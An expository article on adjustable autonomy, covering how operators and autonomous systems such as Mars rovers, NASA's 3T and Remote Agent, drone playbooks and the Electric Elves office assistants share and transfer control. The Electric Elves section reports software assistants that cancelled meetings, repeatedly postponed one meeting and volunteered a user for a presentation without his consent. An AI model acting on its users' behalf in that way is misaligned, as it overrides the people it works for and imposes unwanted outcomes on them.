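# Adjustable autonomy: how people and autonomous machines share and transfer control

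## What adjustable autonomy is

Adjustable autonomy is the ability of a system to change how much it does on its own while it is running. Engineers use the term mostly for machines that normally run themselves but let a person take over some or all of the control, such as robots, spacecraft, drones and aircraft. That person, called the operator, supervises the machine and can also direct it. A transfer of control occurs when a decision or task passes from the machine to the operator, or back.

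In the late 1990s, NASA researchers used the control of a Mars rover as an example that still covers most of the subject. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth and back, which rules out steering a rover from Earth by joystick on any long mission. An astronaut on Mars would not face that delay. But Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues argued in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that an astronaut should not have to steer a rover across long stretches of dull, safe ground either, because crew time would be too scarce. Dozens of people then monitored a space shuttle's systems around the clock, while the reference schedule for a Mars base gave each crew member one hour a day for all monitoring, maintenance and repair.

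When the self-driving rover reaches a place worth a closer look, or a slope that might tip it over, a crew member may want to step in. Sometimes they want to control only the camera while the rover carries on with its mission. At other times they want to control the whole vehicle. Even then, the onboard software should keep them from accidentally draining the batteries (which would cut off communication) or overturning the rover.

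Complete autonomy would not have solved the problem. The rovers of the time were far from being able to follow a command to go out for ten days, find interesting samples and come back safely, and people would sometimes want to do the exploring themselves even if a rover could manage it. A rover that can call a person for help is also simpler to build than a fully autonomous one, because much of the effort in building full autonomy goes into situations that the rover will probably never meet.

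Dorais and colleagues define adjustable autonomy as the property of changing the level of autonomy "to one of many levels while the system operates." In most systems the designer settles the level in advance, or the user gets a bare choice between automatic and manual. The definition leaves open who makes the change: a human user, another system, or the autonomous system itself. "Level of autonomy" is looser than it sounds, too, because the same paper gives it four meanings:

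- How complex the commands are. Finding evidence of layering in a rock takes more autonomy than going straight for 10 meters.
- How many subsystems the machine controls, for instance its wheels and its science instruments or only one of the two.
- When the machine will override a person, as when it refuses a command that would cause harm.
- How long it runs alone, a day or a year.

These can vary independently. A rover might run for a year on very simple commands, or interpret a sophisticated one but need help within the hour. Calling one machine "more autonomous" than another therefore means little unless we specify the sense.

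The stated goal of the design is "to maximize the capability but minimize the necessity of human interaction." A person should be able to do a great deal with the machine but seldom need to. To make supervision easy, Dorais and colleagues want displays that a crew member can scan quickly, with important events and anomalies standing out, so that nobody has to watch constantly. However, someone who seldom has to act may not act well when needed.

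### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Adjustable autonomy builds on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a computer runs the control loop. This loop is the cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a house. If the loop runs on the machine, a long signal delay does much less damage. A rover can react to a rock at once, and the delay only limits how often the operator can give it a new task and find out how the last one went. In *Automation*, Sheridan gives the supervisor six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing trouble, intervening, and learning from what happened.

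Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, came to the subject by studying the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed this field in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report that became famous for its scale of ten levels of automation. The scale countered a popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not. According to a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was never intended as guidance for designers, although critics later faulted it for giving none. The table uses the wording that later became standard, and applies each level to a rover that has to get past a field of boulders.

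| Level | What the computer does | The rover at the boulder field |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | The crew member steers by the camera images |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | It displays every passable route |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It displays the three safest routes |
| 4 | Suggests one | It displays a single route |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It drives the route after a yes |
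| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It drives after one minute unless someone objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It drives and reports the route |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It drives and reports on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It drives and reports what its software rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It drives, and no command can change the route |

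The steps between levels change different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern who comes up with the options, and levels 5 and 6 concern permission. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator hears about the rover's driving, which stays the same. Distance can also remove the difference between two levels. A crew member at the Mars base can use a one-minute veto, but an engineer on Earth may learn of the plan twenty minutes after the rover made it, so for that engineer level 6 works the same way as level 7.

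The scale is also limited because it describes a single decision, and machines do more than decide. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divide the work into four classes of function, usually called stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. They also have to consider how automation affects the person, since Parasuraman and colleagues argue that it replaces some human work but also changes it and can require new coordination.

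The Mars rover shows how the stages capture changes that the ten-level scale can miss. On a routine drive, all four stages run at a high level: the rover takes its own pictures, works out where the ground is safe, picks a path and turns its wheels. If a crew member takes control of the camera, acquiring information becomes manual, at least for that camera. The other stages stay where they were, provided the rover has other sensors to drive by. The rover's rating on the ten-level scale hardly changes, because it still chooses its route as before. If the crew member takes control of the whole vehicle, choosing and acting become manual too, while the software may go on analyzing the terrain and warning of steep slopes. Neither scheme has an obvious place for how long the rover can run alone, one of the four meanings of autonomy given at the start.

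It is just as hard to assign a single level to a real rover. NASA's Perseverance made two drives on Mars, on December 8 and 10, 2025, along routes planned by generative AI. *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models used the same imagery and data as human planners to generate the waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. The rover also made its own choices along the way. *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reconstructs the 246-meter second drive. Human planners use such reconstructions to understand why the rover took one path over the others. The rover's own path choices are at about level 7, since it acted first and people studied the record later. The level for the waypoints depends on what the engineers did with the route before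 it went to Mars. If they had to approve it, the same drive also involved level 5 autonomy.

### Traded and shared, adaptable and adaptive

Person and machine can divide a task by time or work on it together. In traded control they control the same task in turn. Dorais and colleagues imagine a wheat harvest at the Mars base in which the crew lift trays of grown wheat onto a robot, the robot carries them to the harvesting area and brings seedlings back, and the crew put the seedlings in place. In shared control both act on the same task at the same moment, as when a crew member steers the rover and the software trims any command that would roll it over. (People often say "shared" more loosely. A crew member who runs the camera while the rover drives has divided the subsystems with it, and each side has its own task.)

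Trading control creates its own problems at the moment of exchange. An experimental remote arm at MIT in the 1970s let the operator interrupt a programmed task by pulling on the control stick. In one mode, the stick was a master arm that the remote arm copied. The two arms drifted into different positions while the computer was in charge, so the designers had to add a separate takeover state to deal with the mismatch before the operator's movements took effect again.

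Adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the level of automation, is easily confused with adaptive automation, in which the system changes it. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, compares both with static automation, in which the division of work stays fixed unless somebody switches a mode on or off. Static automation cannot adjust when something unexpected happens. Adaptable automation lets pilots keep as much of the flying as they want, but choosing the level adds a task for a pilot who may already have too many. Adaptive automation removes that task by estimating when the pilot needs help, from heart signals, brain activity and eye movements or from facts such as the phase of flight. It can also hand work back when the pilot has too little to do. However, it shifts control based on an estimate, which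 may be wrong.

The borders between these categories are not sharp. Vogl and colleagues cite the autopilot as an example of static automation, because its level stays constant until the pilot intervenes. *What to Automate* (2013) cites it as an example of adaptable automation, because the pilot decides when to turn it on. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on whether turning the autopilot on or off counts as a change of level. In a middle arrangement, called mixed initiative, either the person or the machine may start a change of control.

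### What the operator has to know

Anyone who takes control needs situation awareness, which Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, first defined formally in 1988. Her model has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Suppose the rover stops and alerts the crew. At the first level, a crew member sees that the wheels are turning but the rover isn't moving. At the second, they understand that it has run into soft sand. At the third, they foresee that more power will dig it in deeper, so they try something else, while someone who had reached only the first level might still add power.

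These three levels describe a person's knowledge and are separate from the ten levels of automation, though automation affects that knowledge. A person who only monitors tends to lose track of what is happening, particularly if the machine displays little of what it is doing.

Critics object that the concept of operator awareness can lead to circular reasoning, in which lost awareness explains the operator's bad response and the bad response is the evidence that awareness was lost. This objection applies to many loose explanations of accidents. It has less force against experiments that measure awareness separately, for instance by freezing a simulation and asking the operator what is happening and what will happen next.

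### Three disagreements

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about who should move control. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues let the human set the robot's level of autonomy, and the robot directs itself within that level. Calhoun (2022), in *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, also favors leaving the choice to the human. Vogl and colleagues see more promise in a system that adjusts itself, because a pilot may be overloaded or incapacitated just when the level ought to change. Those who favor human choice worry that a machine will take or return control at the wrong time, while those who favor automatic adjustment worry that the person will be in no state to decide, and both failures are possible in the same aircraft.

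Researchers also disagree about whether control should shift between predefined levels at all. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, object that such levels are always limited in number and fix in advance who does what, which prevents fine adjustments during a mission. They propose reallocating individual tasks and resources whenever the person's and the machine's plans conflict. Other critics would replace levels with a design based on what the person and the machine need from each other. But levels have the advantage that an operator can learn five of them and remember which one is active.

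The remaining disagreement, over whether a person can be relied on to take control, is the most serious because the case for adjustable autonomy depends on it. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out the irony that even highly automated systems still need human beings, and that the classic approach leaves them responsible for abnormal conditions. The operator must then handle the cases that the automation could not, after a long stretch with little to do. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance the out-of-the-loop problem, and some have proposed intermediate levels of automation to keep the operator involved. Mercier and colleagues add that most designs accept the operator's commands without evaluating them, even though the operator can also be mistaken. An early exception is the Mars rover that rejects commands that would drain its batteries.

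## The operator decides when to take control

In one approach, the machine runs itself until the operator asks for control. The software can give warnings, make suggestions or ask for help, but it doesn't change its own level of autonomy. Dorais and colleagues wanted crew members on Mars to be able to step in "at whatever level of control is most appropriate whenever they so choose," and the systems they describe mostly leave that choice to people.

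The main argument for this arrangement is that the operator knows what the mission is for. Planning software scores each plan on quantities its designers chose, such as the area searched or the fuel burned. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues call such planners brittle because they can't account for anything the designers left out. At a Mars base, for example, yesterday's soil analysis might be interesting enough to justify more samples today. A crew member can recognize that at once, but a planner can account for it only if someone has specified how much an interesting result is worth.

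Another reason to let the operator decide is that the operator is responsible for the outcome. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller compares the operator of military drones to a manager with human subordinates. The manager can give loose or detailed instructions, but stays responsible for the outcome and keeps enough authority to match that responsibility. If software could determine when the machine handed back control, the operator would still have to answer for the outcome without having chosen when to take over.

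Operators who change the autonomy level themselves also avoid the surprise mode changes that can happen with adaptive automation. DeKoven and Murphy, in *A Framework for Supporting Teamwork between Humans and Autonomous Systems*, described an Army-oriented system that sets autonomy levels by modeling what the user is trying to do. They acknowledged in 2006 that there was little agreement on which information or algorithms should trigger a shift. More recently, *Teaming with Technology*, which compares results across studies, reported that adaptive systems reliably reduce workload and moderately improve performance. But opaque or badly timed switching can erode trust and narrow the operator's attention. Trust was healthier when people could quickly override the change, which supports giving the operator the final decision even when the system adapts.

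For these reasons, Calhoun argued in a 2022 paper that designers should prioritize adaptable automation over adaptive automation. This doesn't require more manual work, because an operator can delegate nearly everything and still decide what to delegate and when, as in IMPACT, a US Air Force control station for teams of drones.

### A controller with replaceable layers

NASA's Johnson Space Center and its contractors built this idea into an architecture called 3T, after its three tiers of software. The bottom tier is a set of skills, small control loops tied to particular hardware. One skill might adjust the flow of acid or base to keep a tank of water at a set pH. The middle tier, the sequencer, turns skills on and off and changes their settings, for example by choosing a new pH target when conditions change. The top tier is a planner that reasons about goals, resources and time.

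The planner, at the top, breaks a goal into a partly ordered list of tasks. The sequencer breaks each task into smaller steps until it reaches skills that it can activate. The sequencer also starts monitors that watch for particular events. When a monitor detects its event, when time runs out, or when the planner changes the plan, the sequencer stops the current actions or replaces them. For example, if it turns on a heater and the room doesn't get warmer, it can turn on a second heater without waiting for a new plan.

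A person can take the place of any tier. An engineer can choose the overall strategy and leave the sequencer to carry it out, or choose the individual actions and leave the skills to run the hardware. The engineer's commands pass through the software that would otherwise be in control, which doesn't overwrite them while manual control is active. This avoids a common problem with separate manual switches, where a controller registers a person's change as a disturbance and corrects it.

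NASA tried 3T in the fall of 1997, when four people spent 91 days in a sealed chamber at Johnson. Wheat plants in a separate chamber helped turn the crew's carbon dioxide back into oxygen, and an incinerator burned solid waste. The planner managed the stored oxygen, which the crew and the incinerator both needed, and scheduled use of an airlock for planting, harvesting and burning waste. The sequencer controlled the flow of gas between the crew, the plants and the incinerator, and ran recovery procedures when something went wrong.

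The 3T controller ran this gas-transfer system around the clock for 73 days. Engineers could switch off the automatic control of oxygen or carbon dioxide, try routing the gas differently, and then switch the automatic control back on. They could also take a sensor out for calibration, and the controller adjusted to its absence. When the software needed a laboratory result that no sensor could supply, it requested the result from the engineers.

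In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation, or at least 112 hours a week. In 1997, gas transfer took 6 to 8 hours of shift work a week, plus 6 hours for each incineration and 3 hours for each harvest. The crew burned waste every four days and harvested every 16 to 20 days, so gas transfer took about 18 to 20 hours a week in total. Dorais and colleagues report a significant reduction in the engineers' workload, but its size can't be calculated from these figures because the earlier one covers the whole life-support workstation and the later one covers only gas transfer.

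The test was also a fairly easy one for control on request. Life-support systems mostly respond slowly, so an engineer has time to work out what is happening before taking over, whereas a drone operator or a pilot may have only seconds.

The same architecture can also be used when the person does everything. NASA used 3T to build an assistant for the space shuttle's robotic arm, which tracked the steps of a procedure and looked for equipment faults and crew mistakes. The developers ran it on the ground during parts of two shuttle flights, in November 1996 and February 1997, without telling the astronauts. It followed their work even when data dropped out or the crew skipped procedures. Astronauts later tried manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes in a simulator and generally liked them. They asked the team to develop the manual version first, because the shuttle's electronics would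 not support autonomous operation for some time.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent, another NASA system, was designed for spacecraft that are often out of reach. Its mission manager holds a list of goals that may cover several years and sends them to a planner for a short period at a time, such as two weeks. The planner turns each batch into a detailed schedule, with some flexibility in when tasks start and end, and an executive carries it out. A fourth component compares sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what has failed and how to recover. If a sensor shows a valve as closed but other readings make sense only if it is open, this component reports it as open.

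NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test new technologies, including an ion engine and Remote Agent. Its controllers on Earth had four ways to run it:

- They could send traditional command sequences and control everything from the ground.
- They could send conditional sequences, which the onboard software would execute, recovering from faults where necessary.
- They could let the spacecraft follow its own plan while they also sent it individual commands.
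- They could leave it alone, with the software making new plans as needed.

The ground team chose among these modes. In the second, people still wrote the plan, but the spacecraft could fix some problems without waiting for them. In the third, the software wrote the plan and people could add to it. Before launch, NASA planned to give Remote Agent control for one 12-hour period and one six-day period, with simulated faults such as a camera that would not turn off and a thruster stuck closed.

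Remote Agent took control on May 17, 1999. The next morning, the ground team noticed that it had failed to turn off the ion engine when expected. A timing error between two processes had left the executive waiting for a signal that never came. The error had not appeared in ground tests. The team stopped the experiment, took back control and found the cause the same day. They judged that the same timing was unlikely to recur in a short run, so they left the software unchanged and designed a six-hour test, which completed the experiment's remaining objectives on May 21.

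This episode is good evidence for keeping a way to take control that doesn't depend on the autonomous software. It also shows a weakness in relying on a machine to request help, since software that has stopped working may be unable to send a request. The ground team discovered the problem only because they knew what the spacecraft should have been doing by then.

NASA researchers reused Remote Agent's planner and executive in IpexT (Integrated Planning and Execution for Telecommunications), a prototype for managing military satellite links, particularly in a crisis. IpexT normally ran by itself, but operators could intervene at several levels. They could reposition a satellite's beam to change the bandwidth available to a region, or change the priority and quality of a single call, which let them protect an urgent call without taking over the network.

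### Delegating with a playbook

Taking control at a chosen level is harder when a machine has hundreds of possible tasks. Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed organizing the tasks like a sports team's playbook. A coach names a play, and the players know what it involves and work out the details on the field. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation delegation interfaces* argues that this requires the operator and the machine to share a task model that divides large tasks into smaller ones. The operator can then give instructions at any level of the model.

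Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The operator starts by choosing one of three plays, such as "Airfield Denial." In the software's template for this mission, the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, and may have to suppress air defenses before or during the attack. The operator must also supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. A planning program can do the rest, so five selections, including the play, are enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft.

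An operator who wants more control can specify any part of the play in more detail. For the task of flying in, for example, they can choose whether the aircraft travel in formation or dispersed, or set altitude limits. They can also choose particular aircraft and waypoints, and hand the plan back to the software at any stage. If the instructions are impossible, for example because the aircraft don't have enough fuel to reach the target, the planner has to report that.

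Plays are one of several ways to delegate. Miller distinguishes five:

- The operator gives a goal and leaves the method open.
- The operator gives a full or partial plan.
- The operator names actions or situations to avoid.
- The operator names actions or intermediate results that the plan must include.
- The operator states priorities, which the machine uses to compare its options.

The prototype supported the second and fourth. An operator could not yet use it to forbid flying through a particular valley, though Miller expected this to be a fairly small addition.

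In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) says that how much the operator delegates depends on the level of abstraction (how broad the task is), the level of aggregation (how many resources the machine may use) and the level of authority (whether the machine needs permission). His seven levels of authority run from full to none, much like the ten-level scale, but at one of them the machine only watches the person work and offers criticism.

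A single mission can mix these levels. An operator who wants a drone to photograph a target might require approval for the choice of aircraft and the takeoff, give the software full authority over the route, and let it only recommend how to take the photograph. This is more precise than one autonomy setting for the whole drone, but the operator has many more settings to choose and remember.

Miller notes that an operator with the right to override may not manage to intervene in time, and that the intervention itself may make the system unstable. In such cases the operator's formal authority is of little use. Designers have to check, for each task, whether the operator can use the interface's controls in practice.

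### Testing plays in RoboFlag

The best-known tests of the playbook used RoboFlag, a computer game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could call automated plays, such as patrolling a border, or send robots to individual waypoints.

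In the first experiment, where the opposing team was unpredictably offensive or defensive, the delegation interface raised the rate of successful missions and shortened the time they took. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. This fits the argument that the operator supplies something the automation lacks, since an operator with manual control can correct a play that doesn't suit the situation.

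The third experiment, which Furukawa describes in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, compared eight interfaces with either four or eight robots on each side. Depending on the interface, the operator could command single waypoints, plays, or "superplays" that directed a group of robots in offense, defense or a mixture of both. The interfaces also varied in whether a command went to one robot, all of them, or any number the operator selected. Four interfaces were restricted, for instance to sending one robot at a time to a waypoint. The other four were flexible, and the most flexible allowed any type of command for any number of robots.

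People performed better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but not when there were eight. Participants also reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and a higher workload when they had only waypoints than when they had plays.

Furukawa, who took part in the research, suspected that the effort of choosing among so many options had cancelled out the benefit. To test this, Furukawa simulated an operator's mental tasks 1,000 times for each interface and team size. The simulated workload was high for the most flexible interface, particularly with eight robots, and broadly resembled what participants had reported.

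But Furukawa built part of the conclusion into the simulation's assumptions. The simulated operator took longer to decide when there were more options, and was more likely to have to intervene when there were more robots. For waypoint commands to a selected group, the chance of having to intervene was 0.2 with four robots and 0.4 with eight. The first results were also much too low for the interfaces that commanded all robots at once, and they improved after Furukawa changed the assumptions. The simulation therefore shows that the burden of choosing could explain the lost advantage, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as participants being too busy watching eight robots to use any interface well.

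### Changing the planner's priorities

Clare and colleagues think plays may be too limiting for a complex and uncertain mission, because the operator can only choose from what designers have prepared. Their alternative is to let operators change the planner's objective function, the formula that gives each possible plan a score. Designers normally fix the weight of each quantity in the formula, but in the MIT experiment, operators could change the weights during a mission.

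Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles: two search drones, a boat and an armed drone. They had to find and track targets, and destroy hostile ones when their orders allowed it. The planner assigned vehicles to tasks, while the operator identified targets and had to approve every weapon launch. Operators could mark five quantities as priorities: area covered, search tasks completed, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel efficiency. Each priority had a weight of 1, twenty times the 0.05 given to unselected quantities. The exception was hostile targets destroyed, which had a weight of 0 when unselected.

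Each participant used an interface with either a fixed formula, radio buttons that allowed only one priority at a time, or checkboxes that allowed any combination of priorities. Everyone completed two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with new orders every five minutes.

| | Fixed formula | One priority | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mission performance | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
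| Average changes to the formula per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Operators who destroyed a target against orders | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-rated performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

Letting operators set priorities did not significantly improve overall results for area searched, targets found and tracked, or hostile targets destroyed. It did improve some measures of situation awareness. Operators with either adjustable interface were better at updating the identity of unknown targets after receiving new intelligence. Those with checkboxes also answered questions about the mission more accurately than those with radio buttons. They were somewhat more accurate than those with the fixed formula too, but that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

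The radio buttons' one clear advantage was in searching. People who used them found the most targets during the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when searching was the main task. The buttons could set only one priority at a time, which worked well for a single goal. Later orders were more complicated, such as tracking every target while also saving fuel, so these operators had to keep switching between priorities.

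The three operators who broke the rules of engagement did so in the first ten minutes, when their orders forbade destroying anything. Clare and colleagues suggest that the extra switching probably made errors more likely, but three people are too few to establish the cause. The violations also weaken the argument from responsibility, because every launch needed a person's approval and these operators approved launches they had been told not to make.

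Control over the formula didn't make the planner easy to understand either. One participant with checkboxes wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Another, with radio buttons, couldn't see why vehicles were apparently idle while tasks went unassigned. People with checkboxes felt more confident, but satisfaction with the plans did not differ significantly between the groups.

Clare and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which six people planned drone missions in advance, with instructions to maximize the value of targets and minimize time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let participants change the objective function, but they gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control. They had also been considering risk, which the measures did not include. If their concern about risk was sensible, their plans may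 have been better than the scores suggest. Otherwise, greater control made the plans worse, even though participants preferred it. When people and planners pursue different goals, performance scores are not enough to tell which is the case.

### When choosing a level is extra work

The objection that choosing a level of autonomy adds a task is most serious when the operator is busiest. A sudden fault or a new threat makes it more important to change the division of work but leaves less time to think about it. The eight-robot result in RoboFlag and the frequent switching by people who could give the MIT planner only one priority are both consistent with this objection.

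Giving operators more choice doesn't always help, even when they are choosing how much information to see rather than when to take control. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency made people more accurate in using automation. But letting people choose the level of transparency did not make them more accurate than a fixed level did.

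The MIT results also show that operators can have more control without much extra work. Operators who could adjust priorities were no busier overall than those who couldn't, measured both by time spent on tasks and by how busy they said they felt. In the mission with changing orders, people with checkboxes responded faster to two questions sent by chat, which suggests they had some spare attention. They also made fewer than half as many changes as people with radio buttons. An interface that lets operators express what they want in one step can save them work, even if it offers more options.

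Plays similarly reduce the effort of choosing. An operator under pressure can call a familiar play with a few selections and fill in details later, or not at all. Most of the thinking happens beforehand, when designers write the plays and operators learn them in training. This works best for situations that somebody has anticipated. For a new situation, the operator may have to build a plan from smaller pieces, which takes time.

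Defaults can remove the choice in routine cases. In *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues applied defaults to the written procedures that astronauts and ground controllers follow. A person sets each step to manual, automatic or consent, which means the software acts only after someone approves. The settings come from a file prepared in advance, and a step without its own setting takes the procedure's overall setting. People can change the settings before the procedure begins, but only within limits. Procedure writers can mark a step as always manual, for instance because no sensor can confirm that it has worked.

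The team tested the software on a detailed simulation of the International Space Station's power system. They made a power switch trip unexpectedly, which cut off the equipment beyond it, and ran the procedure for diagnosing the fault. They did this once with every step manual and once with some steps automatic, without rewriting the procedure. The test was meant to show that one procedure could support both ways of working. It didn't measure how much effort this would save a crew in an emergency.

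Making these decisions early lets people think about them in a quiet period, and NASA can certify the manual and automatic versions of a step together. But a default can be wrong for the situation that arises. If the software is set to ask for consent and the operator refuses, it stops the procedure and exits, so an operator who refuses during an emergency may have to do the remaining steps too. A default also doesn't help an operator who is too overloaded to notice that it no longer fits, which is the case that advocates of adaptive automation have in mind.

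## The machine decides when to hand over control

An operator can choose when to take control only if they are present, alert and free to think about it. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, point to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster of 2011, where plant workers in hazmat suits, with brief training, steered robots for hours while radiation alarms went off. An operator in that position may be too busy with the cause of the trouble to think of giving the robot more of the work. If the operator collapses or the radio link fails, they can't change anything.

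Each time a decision comes up, the machine can weigh asking a person against acting alone. Asking usually leads to a better decision, but it interrupts the person, who may not answer. Acting alone is fast, but the machine may get it wrong. Early designs often used a single test, such as asking whenever the machine was uncertain or whenever a mistake could do serious harm. Most assumed that the person would answer promptly.

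### Electric Elves and the five-minute time-out

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an office system for which that assumption failed. The system, Electric Elves, helped a research group at the University of Southern California arrange meetings, find presenters and order lunch. Each member had a software assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user's location, contacted the user at a workstation or on a handheld device, and exchanged messages with the other Fridays.

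The most common and most difficult decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew the answer, which Friday had to guess, but constant questions would have been a nuisance. If Friday asked and got no reply, everyone else waited in the meeting room.

The first version learned from its users. At each decision, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of questions. One tree chose the action and the other chose whether to ask first. When the second tree led to a question, Friday waited for the answer indefinitely. The researchers therefore added a time-out: after five minutes without a reply, Friday acted alone. This helped, but when the system began running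 around the clock, it produced four memorable failures:

- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its rule correctly but took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
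- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The time-out was five minutes for every decision, so Friday took control after the same wait whether a mistake would waste a few minutes or cancel a meeting with the director. Scerri and colleagues thought the learning program might eventually have picked up all the special cases, but only from a very large number of examples.

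### Strategies that can take control back

Their replacement was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of moves that the software follows until the decision is made. Some moves give control to a person or to the software, often for a limited time. Others change the arrangements with the rest of the team to allow more time for the decision, for instance by postponing the meeting.

Scerri and colleagues write H for giving control to the human, A for giving it to the software agent, and D for a delay. H(5)A, the rule that failed, means asking the user, waiting five minutes and then acting alone. HDA means asking the user, postponing the meeting if no reply comes, and acting alone if there is still no reply.

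To compare strategies, the software needs estimates of four things:

- **Decision quality**, Q(t), is the average worth of a decision made at time t by whoever has control. It reflects both the chance of a mistake and the harm a mistake would do.
- **Response probability**, P(t), describes how likely a reply is at each moment.
- **The cost of waiting**, W(t), is what the team loses by having no decision until time t. It can rise until a deadline, after which waiting does no further harm.
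- **A delay** has a value, the amount of time it buys, and a cost, such as the inconvenience of moving a meeting.

Without a delay, the expected utility of a strategy is:

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

For each moment, the formula subtracts the penalty for waiting from the value of the decision, then multiplies the result by the probability that the decision arrives at that moment. The integral adds up these products. When control passes to the software, the formula uses the software's decision quality and response probability instead of the user's. A delay carries its own penalty, which the formula subtracts, but it also reduces the penalty for later waiting, as if less time had passed. The software then follows the strategy with the highest total.

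### A worked example

Suppose a person's decision is worth 10 and the machine's is worth 4. The person's reply time is exponential with a mean of 5 minutes, so however long the machine has waited, the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same. Waiting carries no penalty at first, but having no decision at minute 10 carries a penalty of 20.

The chance that the person hasn't replied by minute 10 is e^(−10/5), or about 0.135. If the machine waits indefinitely, it always gets a decision worth 10 eventually, but it has a 0.135 chance of losing 20. The expected utility is 10 − 0.135 × 20, or about 7.29. If the machine takes control back just before minute 10, it avoids that loss but has a 0.135 chance of having to use its own decision, which is worth 6 less. The expected utility is then 10 − 0.135 × 6, or about 9.19.

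If no reply has come by then, the machine can also take a penalty of 1 to get 5 more minutes, then take control back just before minute 15. The chance that it takes the penalty is 0.135, but the chance that it has to use its own decision falls to e^(−15/5), or about 0.05. The total is 10 − 0.135 × 1 − 0.05 × 6, or about 9.57. The table compares this person with one who takes 20 minutes to reply on average.

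| Strategy | Mean reply time of 5 minutes | Mean reply time of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 4 | 4 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 7.29 | −2.13 |
| Ask, then take control back just before minute 10 | 9.19 | 6.36 |
| Ask, buy 5 minutes if necessary, then take control back | 9.57 | 6.56 |

With the slower person, waiting indefinitely becomes much worse than never asking, but asking with a plan to take control back is still better than acting alone. The delay adds 0.38 with the faster person and 0.20 with the slower one. It would add the most, about 0.50, with someone whose mean reply time is near 10 minutes. Beyond a mean of about 27 minutes, the delay would do more harm than good, because five more minutes would seldom bring a reply. Scerri and colleagues also found in their model that a delay helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

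The example leaves out the loss from interrupting the person. Asking the slower person gains at most 2.56 over acting alone, so the machine shouldn't ask if that loss is more than 2.56.

Taking control back is worthwhile here because all the harm from waiting comes at minute 10. If the harm instead grew at a constant rate and a reply were equally likely in every minute, each further minute of waiting would be as worthwhile as the last. Scerri and colleagues show that, in that case, a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting.

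### Strategies in daily use

In a real office the estimates keep changing. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their workstations but about an hour on a handheld device, so the best strategy could change when somebody left their desk. Scerri and colleagues handled this with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical method for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. It requires the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the resulting reward or penalty. An algorithm then calculates the best action for every state, taking later consequences into account.

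A meeting's state included who had control, whether the user had replied, where the user was and how much time was left. Each meeting had 2,800 possible states. Asking the user by phone carried a higher penalty than asking through a window on their screen, and wrongly cancelling a meeting carried a large penalty. The designers also gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, which ruled out another series of 50 postponements. Because the calculation looked ahead, one long delay scored better than many short ones.

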